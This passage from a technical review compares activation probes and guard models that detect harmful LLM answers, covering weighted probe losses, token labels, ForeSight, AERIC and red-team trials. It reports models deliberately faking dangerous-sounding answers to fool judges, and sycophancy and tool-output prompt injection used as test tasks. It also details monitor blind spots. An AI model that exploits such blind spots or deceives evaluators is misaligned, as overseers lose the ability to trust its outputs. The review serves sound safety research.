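If one token has a logit of 8 and each of the 15 before it has a logit of −4, the average is −3.25, so a single alarming word does not make the passage look harmful. A window of about 16 tokens worked best of the lengths the researchers tried.

Each position t then gets a weight that grows with its averaged logit, and the loss for the exchange is the weighted sum of the losses at all positions:

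w_t = exp(z̄_t/τ) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s/τ)

L = Σ_t w_t · BCE(y, sigmoid(z̄_t))

Here y is the label of the whole exchange and BCE is the cross-entropy loss from the first section. The temperature τ controls how uneven the weights are. A very high value makes them nearly equal, and a very low one puts nearly all the weight on the highest-scoring position. Anthropic used τ = 1.

The table shows an example exchange with four positions. The probe gives low scores to the first two, which belong to a harmless opening, and a high score to the last.

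| Position | Averaged logit | Weight | Loss if the exchange is harmful | Loss if it is safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 0.006 | 3.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | −3 | 0.006 | 3.05 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.118 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.870 | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| Equal-weight average | | | 1.73 | 0.73 |
| Weighted sum | | | 0.23 | 1.93 |

If the exchange is harmful, the probe did well to give the opening a low score and the harmful passage a high one. The equal-weight loss is still 1.73, with 88% of it from the opening, while the weighted loss is only 0.23. If the exchange is safe, the high score at the end is a false alarm that would have stopped the answer. The weighted loss for this mistake is 1.93, more than twice its equal-weight loss.

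The weights also resolve most of the conflict over a shared opening. *SingProbe Technical Report* (Cui, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains this effect for a similar loss. In the harmful exchange above, each opening position has a weight of only 0.006 because the later passage has nearly all the weight. In a safe exchange where all four positions score −3, each has a weight of 0.25. The safe example therefore affects the opening's score about 40 times as strongly as the harmful one does. If the weights stayed fixed, the best score for the opening would be about 0.02 instead of 0.5.

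One drawback is that the weights depend on the probe's own scores, which are close to random when training starts. Cui and colleagues at Ant Group therefore begin with nearly equal weights and make them more uneven as the scores spread out. They compared three losses on the same data and model, using a small attention network as the probe and their reimplementation of Anthropic's loss.

| Loss | F1, whole answers | AUROC, whole answers | AUROC, individual tokens |
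|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.854 | 0.974 | 0.923 |
| Anthropic's weights | 0.865 | 0.988 | 0.948 |
| Weights that start nearly equal | 0.873 | 0.989 | 0.948 |

F1 is an average over eight datasets, and AUROC is an average over three others. Anthropic's weights clearly did better than equal weights, especially at locating the harm within a response. Starting with nearly equal weights added little further improvement.

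Another drawback is that a few high-scoring tokens can decide the outcome. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, a follow-up with co-authors from Anthropic, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) found that such probes raise false alarms on legitimate technical discussions that use the same vocabulary as harmful requests. They replaced the weights with an average of the eight highest-scoring 16-token windows, and penalised uneven scores in safe exchanges. On chemistry questions, the area under a curve that emphasises low false-alarm rates rose by 2–3 percentage points on each of three models, although on one the gain was no larger than the variation between runs. Neighbouring windows share 15 of their 16 tokens, so one high-scoring token can still raise all eight. He, Sel and colleagues report that their probe also does worse on long professional conversations full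 of technical terms.

### Labelling the tokens instead

A developer could avoid the problem by labelling each token. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, did this for FineHarm, a collection of 29,000 exchanges. They first tried two methods that didn't give sensible labels: asking a strong language model to pick out the harmful words, and comparing the word probabilities of a safety-trained model with those of an uncensored version. Instead, they had a language model label each sentence, then marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives in harmful sentences as harmful and all other words as benign.

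In FineHarm, only 46% of the sentences and 33% of the words in harmful answers to harmful prompts are labelled harmful. Giving each sentence the label of its whole answer would therefore mislabel more than half of these sentences.

Li and colleagues used these labels to train the Streaming Content Monitor. It reads text, not activations, so it is a guard model rather than a probe. They built it from Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. One part of its loss compares each token's score with the token label, and another compares a score for the whole answer with the answer label. A third part keeps the two kinds of score consistent:

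L_logic = −log(1 − c + c·m)

where c is the score for the whole answer and m is the highest score of any token. If the monitor calls the answer harmful (c = 0.9) but finds no harmful token (m = 0.2), this loss is 1.27. If it also finds a clearly harmful token (m = 0.95), the loss is 0.05.

The monitor stops an answer once it has flagged k tokens. Raising k from 1 to 10 increased precision from about 0.84 to 0.98 and reduced recall from 0.99 to 0.91. For comparison, Li and colleagues trained ordinary detectors on complete answers and ran them on both complete and partial ones. This comparison uses F1 scores averaged over harmful and benign answers.

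| Model size | Ordinary detector, complete answer | Ordinary detector, partial answers | Streaming Content Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.957 | 0.888 | 0.956 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.982 | 0.878 | 0.979 |
| 7 billion | 0.928 | 0.786 | 0.975 |

Ordinary detectors did much worse on partial answers, mostly because they raised more false alarms. The largest detector flagged 37% of the benign answers. The Streaming Content Monitor did about as well as, or better than, a detector that had read the complete answer, and it stopped harmful answers after 18% of their tokens on average.

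These results can't come from the prompt alone. FineHarm has 12,677 harmful and 6,091 benign answers to harmful prompts, so a perfect detector of harmful prompts would have an F1 of about 0.78. But the dataset has only 160 harmful answers to benign prompts, compared with 10,154 benign ones. About 16 of the 160 would be in the test set, and missing all of them would lower recall by little more than one percentage point.

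The monitor may also have identified some harmful answers by the style of the model that wrote them, which is an easier cue than their content. In the initial pool, all the benign answers came from the WildGuard dataset, while about 40% of the harmful ones came from an uncensored model that Li and colleagues ran themselves.

A more basic weakness of token labels is that harm often depends on how words combine. For example, a dose in milligrams can be harmful only because the child taking it is two. Cui and colleagues inspected FineHarm by hand and found many wrong token labels. For their own test set, SingStreamBench, they had a language model read each answer one sentence at a time and mark the first point where the text so far was unsafe. They checked the 210 cases in the core version by hand.

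*Predict, Don't React* (2026) presents a guard model that scores each partial answer by how harmful its likely continuations are, rather than marking the point where the answer becomes harmful. An opening that leads to harm half the time should therefore score 0.5.

A probe can also make this kind of forecast. Cui and colleagues sampled eight continuations for each of 500 prompts with safe partial answers. About 2% of the continuations were unsafe in the cases with the lowest probe scores, compared with 43% in those with the highest. Some of the probe's predictive power may come from the prompts rather than the partial answers, because both differed between cases.

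### Results on red-team exchanges

Anthropic tested its probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers sought information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of them had contributed to the training data. A language model graded each answer against a list of the details that an unprotected model would give. An attack counted as successful if the answer was harmful and the probe never raised a flag. Anthropic set the threshold so that the probe would refuse 0.1% of the exchanges in WildChat, a collection of ordinary conversations.

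With the probe, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. This was lower than with a small guard model and almost as low as with a guard built from Claude Haiku 4.5, which is about three times the size of the small one. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the guards did. The 1.4% may also understate the share of harmful answers that the probe missed. For example, if the model refused half of the attacks, the probe would have missed 2.8% of the harmful answers.

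The probe did worst when trained without averaging or weighting, better with either, and best with both. It did worse when it read fewer layers. Training on the highest score so far is closer to how a live monitor works, but the weighted loss did better.

Combining the probe with the Haiku guard reduced the attack success rate well below what either achieved alone. The combination is a weighted average of their logits. The researchers chose the weights on the test data, which can inflate results, but equal weights did almost as well. Combining two guards helped much less. The probe's scores were less correlated with the Haiku guard's than the two guards' scores were with each other, so the probe was more likely than a second guard to catch what the Haiku guard missed.

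### The trial on production traffic

The final system, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, runs the probe on every exchange and calls the Haiku guard only when the probe's score exceeds a threshold. It then combines the two logits:

z_final = 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_guard

If the probe gives 2 and the guard gives −4, the result is −0.7, so the guard can overrule a moderately suspicious probe.

Anthropic ran the system in a shadow deployment on real traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. A shadow deployment normally scores live traffic without acting on it. Of all queries, the probe escalated about 5.5% and the full system flagged 0.05%.

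Anthropic did not report how many of the flags were correct, so the trial gives neither precision nor recall. The false-alarm rate was at most about 0.05%, since false alarms cannot outnumber flags. Most of the flags could still have been wrong. If 10 of the 100,000 queries were harmful and the system caught 8, the other 42 flags would be false alarms.

Red-teamers also attacked each version of the system. An attack counts as a serious vulnerability in the table if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

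| System | Relative computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate guards for prompt and answer | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One guard for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small guard, then larger guard | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and guard combined | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is large and clear, but the improvement in security is less certain. The last system had the lowest rate of serious vulnerabilities, about 0.005 per thousand queries, but this figure is based on a single case. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028, which includes the rates of all the other systems. The protected models and some of the target questions also changed between rounds.

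### Harm outside the tests

Anthropic's harmful test cases all came from people who wanted harmful answers, and its harmless ones came mostly from ordinary conversations. In the four-cell test, these are harmful answers to harmful prompts and safe answers to benign prompts. A detector of malicious prompts would also do well on these cases. *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives no detection rate for harmful answers to benign prompts.

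The system scores both the prompt and the answer, because some answers can be judged only alongside their prompt. A flag on either counted as a successful defence, so the 1.4% does not measure how much the probe relied on the answer. The prompt may account for much of the result. Anthropic's first guard for whole exchanges was one it had trained on prompts, and it worked well on exchanges without retraining.

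The training rules also cover only weapons, so there is no reason to expect the probe to flag text about a paracetamol overdose.

Ant Group's probes cover more kinds of harm, but their training has a similar gap. In the synthetic training data, Cui and colleagues paired harmful prompts with both harmful answers and refusals, which discourages a probe from flagging an exchange for its prompt alone. But they paired benign prompts only with good answers. A probe could fit these examples by learning that an answer is harmful when it complies with a malicious request, and it would then miss harmful answers to benign prompts, such as the overdose.

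Cui and colleagues built a separate probe to detect medical mistakes, which are closer to the parent's case. These mistakes include wrong doses and drugs that are unsafe for a particular patient. The probe monitors a medical language model with 100 billion parameters. On new answers, its AUROC was 0.85, but its recall was low at practical thresholds.

| False-alarm limit | Recall | Precision on the test set | Precision if 1% of answers were harmful |
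|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52% | 92% | 5% |
| 5% | 32% | 94% | 6% |
| 1% | 12% | 97% | 11% |

The high precision on the test set is possible because about 70% of its answers were harmful, judging from the published rates. The last column uses the formula from the first section and assumes that false alarms reach the limit. Some of the detection could also come from recognising risky topics. The results cannot rule this out because they do not compare right and wrong answers to the same question.

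## Whether activations reveal response harm that the text does not

Anthropic's probe stopped almost as many attacks as a guard model while using a tiny fraction of the computation. Probes would be even more valuable if they could detect harm that a reader of the text would miss.

As explained earlier, activations contain no information that the text lacks, but they may make it easier to tell what the model knows or is about to do. They can help most before an answer is finished or when its wording is misleading. Once the answer is complete, the harm is usually visible in the text. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that several studies found access to a model's internals less helpful than hoped when the transcript was already enough to answer the question.

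### Fair comparisons

The literature review in *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports mixed results from direct comparisons of probes and guard models. Many of these comparisons are uneven because a probe usually trains on labels from the benchmark used to test it, while a guard model applies its developer's definition of harm. If the probe scores higher, the reason may be its training rather than its access to activations.

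*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), which predicts when an AI agent will leak a secret, compares its probe with a simple word-frequency classifier trained on the same labelled cases. It also ranks each case only against others from the same scenario and round, so a score that depends only on the scenario and round gets exactly 0.5. *AERIC* (2026) gives its monitor and the guards the same partial responses.

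Controls that use only the visible text can reverse a result. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), probes seemed to predict whether a model's written conclusions were correct, but ten simple features of the visible answer, such as its length and format, predicted this better. With carefully checked labels, the features reached an AUROC of 0.95–0.97, compared with 0.82–0.84 for the probes. Most of the models' failures were fragments and half-finished conclusions, which are easy to see in the text. The study tested correctness rather than harm, but the same control would suit a harm probe.

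### Forecasts from the first token

*ForeSight*, by Wang and colleagues (a different team from the one behind *False Sense of Security*), forecasts whether the finished answer will be harmful from the activations just after its first token. For each layer, it trains a linear classifier with a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero. It then measures how much each number j in the activation matters:

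a_j = |W_harmful,j − W_safe,j|

The two weights are the classifier's weights on number j for the harmful and safe labels. ForeSight keeps the numbers with the highest a_j until their a_j values add up to at least 35% of the total. If the values were 4, 3, 2 and 1, it would keep only the first, which is 40% of the total.

ForeSight groups the remaining numbers that rise and fall together across the training examples and replaces each group with its average. It gives more weight to averages from layers whose classifiers did better on validation data. It then joins the weighted averages from all layers and passes them to a small neural network. On Mistral-7B, this reduced 131,072 numbers to 640 and raised F1 from 0.80 to 0.88 compared with using all of them.

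Wang and colleagues tested ForeSight on answers that Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B gave to prompts from five safety benchmarks. They compared it with guard models given the first ten tokens of each answer. They also compared it with Latent Guard, which compares activations with class averages, after retraining it on first-token activations and the response labels. The table gives F1 averaged over the five benchmarks.

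| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| ForeSight | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Latent Guard, as published | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Latent Guard, on the same scale as the others | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3Guard, ten tokens | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Llama Guard 3, ten tokens | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| RoBERTa text classifier, ten tokens | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| ForeSight, trained on a different benchmark | 0.52 | 0.63 |

Latent Guard has two rows because its published scores appear to use a different kind of F1. The accuracy and F1 figures for ForeSight and the guards are consistent with an average of the F1 for harmful answers and the F1 for safe answers. Latent Guard's figures are consistent with the F1 for harmful answers alone, which is much lower when harm is rare. Converting Latent Guard's scores to the average shrinks ForeSight's lead on Qwen3-8B from 28 points to 5. Latent Guard then scores slightly higher than ForeSight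 on one benchmark for each model.

The scale matters so much because Qwen3-8B rarely gave harmful answers. Its published results on the HarmEval benchmark are consistent with a test set of 94 answers, only one of which was harmful.

| Detector | Found the harmful answer | False alarms | Accuracy | F1, harmful answers only | F1, average of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForeSight | yes | 1 | 98.9% | 0.67 | 0.83 |
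| Latent Guard | yes | 2 | 97.9% | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Llama Guard 3 | yes | 9 | 90.4% | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| RoBERTa | no | 0 | 98.9% | 0 | 0.50 |

RoBERTa has the same accuracy as ForeSight even though it flagged nothing. High accuracy with a low F1 is a sign of this problem. ForeSight's apparent 33-point lead over Latent Guard on this benchmark results from a single false alarm and the change of scale.

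### What the guards could see

The comparison with guard models is less informative than it looks. Wang and colleagues say they gave the guards both the prompt and the first ten tokens of the answer, but according to the printed instructions, the guards received only the start of the answer. If the guards did not get the prompt, they could infer almost nothing from an opening such as "Here are the steps you should follow". Guards also judge only the text already written, so a guard that correctly finds no harm in ten tokens is counted as wrong if the answer turns harmful later.

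RoBERTa was trained on the same labels as ForeSight, but it received only the answer tokens, while ForeSight's activations also carry information about the prompt. A better control would be a text classifier trained on both the prompt and the opening of the answer. Mishra and colleagues came close to this with classifiers trained on prompts with full responses and then applied to partial ones.

ForeSight may mostly detect whether the model has started to refuse. The prompts came from collections of harmful, toxic or jailbreak-related requests, to which safe answers are usually refusals. Wang and colleagues list safe or evasive answers flagged because of a sensitive prompt as one type of error. ForeSight's classifier was less accurate when they applied it at the end of the prompt, which suggests that the first response token adds useful information. But they did not retrain the classifier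 for that position, so the change of position alone could explain the drop.

### Clear cases and new benchmarks

Three language models judged each complete answer, and Wang and colleagues kept only the answers on which all three agreed. This removed about a quarter of Llama's answers and 13% of Qwen's, but among answers that at least one judge called harmful, it removed 47% for Llama and 67% for Qwen. ForeSight's scores tended to rise with the number of judges who called an answer harmful, but the average rank correlation was only 0.34, where 1 would be a perfect match.

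The judges saw the answer without the prompt. If a model gave a parent the adult paracetamol dose for a child and did not repeat the child's age, the judges could not have identified the dose as dangerous. ForeSight would give the right and wrong answers the same score if both began with the same word.

ForeSight also did worse on unfamiliar benchmarks. When Wang and colleagues trained it on one benchmark and tested it on the other four, average F1 fell from 0.73 to 0.52 on Llama and from 0.77 to 0.63 on Qwen. Qwen3Guard, which saw little text and wasn't trained on any of these benchmarks, scored higher than ForeSight on Llama (0.62) but lower on Qwen (0.55).

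*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, June 2026) tested a similar idea, with probes on the first few tokens of answers, but its detection rates are not usable evidence for or against such probes. In November 2026, Mitra added a note that errors in the evaluation code leave the paper's empirical results unsupported, including those for the response-time probe.

### Reading the model's reasoning

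Stronger evidence for activations comes from reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) cut the reasoning off after each sentence, had the model answer from there and labelled the answer safe or unsafe. They then trained a linear probe to predict the label from the activation at the end of the truncated reasoning. The table shows the results for s1.1-7B, an open reasoning model. F1 here treats safe answers as the positive class.

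| Benchmark | Linear probe | GPT-4.1-nano reading the reasoning | Trained text classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| SORRY-Bench | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| HarmBench | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

The text classifier, a fine-tuned ModernBERT, learned from the same kind of labels as the probe, so training alone does not explain the gap. The probe also beat GPT-4.1 and graduate students on a test of 60 cases. The monitored model's reasoning could be misleading. In one case it wrote that the task was illegal and that it should not respond, but then gave harmful instructions.

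The probe's advantage was less consistent on other models. On two DeepSeek reasoning models, it still had the highest F1 on StrongREJECT, but not the highest area under the precision-recall curve. A harm classifier that read the reasoning paragraph by paragraph matched the probe's area of 0.53 on one model and exceeded it on the other, with 0.61 compared with 0.54. The probe's higher F1 on these models may partly reflect a better threshold.

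In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with newer text monitors. On the unmodified reasoning model, the probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe answers) was 69–74% on the same three benchmarks, compared with 64–68% for the better of two text monitors. Only the probe was trained, so this gap of 4–8 points could come from either the activations or the training.

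All these prompts were harmful, so the task was mostly to predict whether the model would refuse or comply. The results support using activations to predict that decision, but they do not show that activations would reveal a dangerous mistake in an answer to a harmless question.

### Answers that only look harmful

The text of an answer can also make it look more harmful than it is. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) found that some models respond to harmful requests with instructions that sound dangerous but are deliberately wrong. One model described how to synthesise chemicals that do not exist. The judges tested read either the answer alone or the request and the answer, and all of them mistook these fake answers for harmful ones.

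The researchers trained a linear probe on facts that a model stated under instructions to be honest or dishonest. They then told three models with 32 billion parameters to fake their answers to harmful requests. The probe marked more than 99% of these answers as dishonest, compared with less than 5% of answers to ordinary requests. Combining this probe with a harm detector could therefore avoid some false alarms.

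The ordinary requests differed in topic as well as honesty, so the researchers also used maths problems reworded to involve harmful topics. If a model could solve the harmless version but got the harmful one wrong after being told to deceive, the researchers could verify the deception. On these problems, the probe's average F1 over eight models was 0.49, and the average for GPT-5, which read both the model's reasoning and its answer, was 0.47. On QwQ-32B, where detection worked best, both scored 0.96.

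GPT-5 probably did well because the models often wrote down their intention to deceive. The activations revealed information missing from the final answer, but a capable reader could find much the same information in the reasoning. Neither method would necessarily help with an honest mistake, such as when a model believes the adult dose is right for a child.

### The original computation and a replay

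A probe can read activations from the run that produced the answer or from a later run on the same text. If the original activations contain information about the model's behaviour that the later ones lack, a monitor that reads the original ones should do better. Oldfield, Im and colleagues tested this in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026), keeping the model and the type of monitor the same.

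In their main task, a model read an anecdote and chose one of two answers about whether the writer was in the wrong. The user's message included a hint towards one answer. The monitor had to predict whether the model would have answered differently without the hint, which would be a form of sycophancy. In a second task, an instruction hidden in a tool's output told the model to accept a code change.

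The monitor was a set of small trainable additions to the model, switched on only after the conversation ended. It then answered a yes-or-no question using the activations from the whole conversation. To test whether it could detect information that was not in the text, Oldfield and colleagues either added a random vector to one model's activations or subtracted it. The monitor learned to tell which they had done.

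Separate monitors were trained on the original run and on each of three altered versions. The first version paraphrased the input, the second quoted the entire exchange in a single message, and the third replayed the exchange word for word with an added system prompt. Every monitor had to predict what happened in the original run. These are the AUROCs for the sycophancy task.

| Source of the prediction | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
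|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Quoted in one message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Replayed with a system prompt | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Paraphrased | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Model's confidence in its answer | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The original run had the highest average in every setting, but it beat the strongest altered version by at most 0.014. The last row uses only the gap between the log-probabilities of the two possible answers in the original run, with no trained monitor. If the model gave the hinted answer only a slightly higher probability, the hint had probably changed its answer.

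The original run helped more on a harder group of cases, where paraphrasing the question changed the answer the model gave without the hint. All the methods did worse on these cases, but the monitor trained on the original run kept the highest average AUROC on all four models, often by a larger margin. The confidence score's AUROC was up to 0.275 lower than on the other cases. An average over all cases can therefore understate how much the original run helps on the harder ones.

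The monitor still used activations from the same model in the replayed versions, so the experiment does not show that a monitor reading only the text would do as well. It does suggest that a developer who saved only the text could rerun the model on it later with little loss in monitoring performance.

This evidence applies only indirectly to harmful content. Whether a hint changed the model's answer depends on what the model would have answered without it, which the transcript does not show. But the prompt and answer are enough to tell if the model recommended the adult dose for a two-year-old. The original run might therefore matter even less for response harm, but Oldfield and colleagues did not test this.

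### Asking the model about the text

Another way to detect harm is to give a model the finished text and ask whether it is harmful. *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) compares this with probes on a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. It also combines the two in prompted probing, which adds a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" after the text and trains a linear probe on the activation at the last token. David and Fomin's method for user prompts, described earlier, works similarly.

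Prompted probing did best when there were few labelled examples. With enough examples, ordinary probes could also beat the model's own yes-or-no answer. That answer was still a strong baseline, and it might have been stronger if Tillman and Mossing had refined the question or let the model reason first.

If the activations and the model's answer each contained information about harm that the other lacked, combining them should help. Tillman and Mossing trained a second classifier on the probe's score and the model's answer, but it did not substantially outperform the better of the two alone. They also report informally that a much smaller text moderation model matched or slightly exceeded their best methods. That model was trained on a different, larger dataset, so having more labels could explain its result.

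The labels for harassment and violence don't separate prompt harm from response harm. Experts labelled 2,610 passages, which included isolated prompts, conversations and fragments of conversations. A passage could count as violent because of what the user wrote, even if the model refused.

Probes had a much clearer advantage at detecting false answers to obscure factual questions, a task closer to the overdose case. But Tillman and Mossing kept only questions that the model answered correctly in all five attempts or wrongly in all five, so the question alone determined the label. A probe could succeed by recognising the kind of question that the model gets wrong, without detecting anything about a particular answer.

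### Prompt labels and response labels

The same confusion affects comparisons between benchmarks. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi, 2026) trained small neural networks as probes on the final-layer activations of Llama-3.1-8B and compared their scores with published scores for guard models. Each probe had 12.6 million parameters, while most of the guard models had 7 or 8 billion.

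| Dataset | What the label describes | Probe F1 | F1 of other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, direct requests only | prompt | 0.99 | — |
| AEGIS 2.0 | prompt | 0.84 | 0.77–0.82 |
| BeaverTails | response | 0.83 | 0.72–0.90 |

The 0.99 on WildJailbreak is a score for recognising harmful requests, and the test left out the dataset's jailbreak prompts. This score is not comparable to the 0.83 on BeaverTails, where the label depends on the response. The probe beat all three guards on AEGIS 2.0, but it had trained on examples from that dataset.

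BeaverTails is the only one of the three datasets with labels for responses, and several text-based classifiers did better than the probe on it. WildGuard scored 0.84, GPT-4 0.86 and a guard model called BeaverDam 0.90. Khatri and colleagues say they pass each prompt through the model and take the activation at the prompt's last token, but they do not explain whether the input included the BeaverTails answers. If not, the probe was predicting the harm of answers that were missing from the model's input.

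## Tests on harmful answers to benign prompts

Few tests of activation monitors contain many harmful answers to benign prompts. The closest evidence comes from AERIC, a monitor for harm that is not obvious from the wording, and from models whose training leads them to answer ordinary questions harmfully.

### How AERIC scores an answer

The monitor in *AERIC* (May 2026) takes activations from the eighth-to-last layer of Qwen3-8B or Gemma-4-E4B. A fixed projection reduces each activation to 128 numbers, and the monitor computes three linear scores from them. Here h_t is the reduced activation on token t of the answer, and p is a summary of the activations on the prompt.

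The hazard score estimates whether harm is about to begin:

f_t = w_f·h_t + b_f

Its training label is 1 on the token where the harm starts and on the 16 tokens before it, and 0 elsewhere. If an answer turns harmful at token 40, tokens 24 to 40 get the label 1. The training answers come from FineHarm.

The support score lowers the alarm:

c_t = w_c·h_t + b_c

Training raises this score on safe, supportive or calming answers and lowers it on text that is harmful or about to become harmful. The score is meant to prevent false alarms when an answer deals properly with a distressing subject, such as self-harm.

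The paired score measures whether the answer has moved away from the prompt in an unsafe direction:

r_t = w_r·(h_t − p) + b_r

The monitor combines the three and smooths the result with a moving average:

g_t = f_t − α·c_t + β·r_t

m_t = 0.3·g_t + 0.7·m_{t−1}

Suppose α is 1, β is 0.5 and the previous average is 0.1. A token with a hazard score of 1.2, a support score of 0.8 and a paired score of 0.5 has g = 1.2 − 0.8 + 0.25 = 0.65, and the average rises to 0.265. If the support score were 2 instead, g would be −0.55 and the average would fall below zero.

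The three scores use only 387 trained parameters in total. In a speed test, they increased Qwen3-8B's response time by 2.3%, while the guard model Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B increased it by 79%.

### Why paired answers remove the prompt shortcut

The paired score learns from 981 prompts that each have a safe and an unsafe answer. Its loss compares the two:

L = max(0, 1 − r_unsafe + r_safe)

If the unsafe answer scores 0.4 and the safe one 0.1, the loss is 0.7. It reaches zero once the unsafe answer scores at least 1 higher. The prompt summary is the same for both answers, so it cancels:

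r_unsafe − r_safe = w_r·(h_unsafe − p) − w_r·(h_safe − p) = w_r·(h_unsafe − h_safe)

Anything that both answers' activations encode about the prompt cancels in the same way. In a toy example, an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 if the prompt is malicious, and the second is 1 if the answer is harmful. After a malicious prompt, the harmful answer's activation is (1, 1) and the safe answer's is (1, 0). After a benign prompt, they are (0, 1) and (0, 0). The difference is (0, 1) in both cases, so the probe's weight on the first number doesn't affect the loss. In the earlier example with unpaired exchanges, the best probe gave more weight to the prompt than to the answer.

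Matched training data also reduced false alarms in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*. The same data improved a text-only filter, so the benefit doesn't depend on activations.

AERIC is only partly protected, however. The hazard and support scores do not use this paired loss, and almost all the harmful answers in FineHarm follow harmful prompts. The pairs come from Anthropic's human-preference data, and the developers also used its red-teaming data, where people try to provoke harmful answers. If most of the paired prompts are malicious, the main difference between the two answers may be that one complies and the other refuses. A score that has learned this difference would have little to detect in a harmful answer to a parent's innocent question about paracetamol.

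A separate test on harmful requests suggests that the prompt still affects what the monitor flags. When Qwen3-8B was told to answer HarmBench requests directly, the monitor flagged 57.5% of the answers within the first eight tokens and 64% within 64. Eight tokens rarely contain much harmful text, so many of these flags probably depend on the prompt or on early signs of compliance.

### Results on two datasets

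The developers tested the monitor on two datasets that they had not used to train it. DiaSafety is a collection of short conversational exchanges, and Harmful Advice is a collection of answers to people seeking advice. The table gives AUROC with 95% confidence intervals.

| Detector | DiaSafety | Harmful Advice |
|---|---|---|
| AERIC on Qwen3-8B | 0.714 (0.684–0.743) | 0.858 (0.822–0.893) |
| AERIC on Gemma-4-E4B | 0.718 (0.688–0.747) | 0.829 (0.786–0.869) |
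| Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B | 0.683 (0.651–0.713) | 0.822 (0.783–0.858) |
| WildGuard | 0.686 (0.659–0.712) | 0.678 (0.657–0.701) |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 0.490 (0.456–0.524) | 0.371 (0.317–0.426) |

AERIC had the highest AUROC on both datasets, but its lead over Qwen3Guard was at most 0.036 and the intervals overlap. All the detectors scored the same answers, so an interval for the difference would be more informative, but *AERIC* does not give one. ShieldGemma, a guard model from Google, did badly, partly because the test used it to look only for dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexual content.

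The comparison is also unfair to WildGuard because it gave only a yes or no for each answer. Its published scores on Harmful Advice are consistent with it flagging 157 of 440 harmful answers (36% recall) and none of the 110 safe ones. No recall figures exist for AERIC at a fixed false-alarm rate on these datasets. If AERIC's scores for harmful and safe answers were normally distributed with equal variance, its AUROC of 0.858 would mean about 45% recall at a 5% false-alarm rate and 21% at 1%. Its AUROC of 0.714 on DiaSafety would mean about 20% and 6% recall at the same rates.

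The results also don't show how early the monitor would have raised the alarm, because they use the moving average at the end of each answer. The last ten tokens have 97% of the weight in that average, so a dangerous dose in the middle of an answer affects the score only if the later activations still carry information about it.

The developers also measured how much each score contributes, using Qwen3-8B.

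| Scores used | AUROC, DiaSafety | AUROC, Harmful Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | 0.684 | 0.687 |
| Hazard and support | 0.699 | 0.843 |
| Hazard, support and paired | 0.714 | 0.858 |

The paired score added about 0.015 on each dataset. This is weak evidence that pairing helps, since the gains are small and reported without intervals. The developers also chose α and β by "development AUROC" without specifying the data. They tried β = 0, which turns the paired score off, so including the score could not have lowered the AUROC on the data they used to choose.

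### How benign the DiaSafety prompts are

In *On the Safety of Conversational Models*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) built DiaSafety from Reddit conversations, existing datasets and the output of early chatbots. They kept only replies that seem harmless in isolation. For example, agreeing with someone is harmless unless that person has just praised an act of violence.

The dataset has 11,492 exchanges, 45% of them unsafe, but it doesn't label whether the prompts are harmful. Its categories roughly indicate how many user messages are benign.

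| Category | Exchanges | Unsafe | User's messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offending the user | 1,521 | 58% | mixed, including insults |
| Ignoring a risk to the user | 1,940 | 48% | mostly people in distress |
| Giving medical advice | 2,611 | 36% | medical questions |
| Agreeing with toxic statements | 3,210 | 45% | mostly toxic |
| Expressing bias | 2,210 | 44% | mixed |

Messages about distress and medical questions are mostly benign and make up 40% of the exchanges. Toxic statements make up 28%, and the remaining 32% are mixed. The benign share is therefore probably between 40% and 72%. AERIC's results are not broken down by category, so the AUROC on benign messages could be higher or lower than the overall 0.71.

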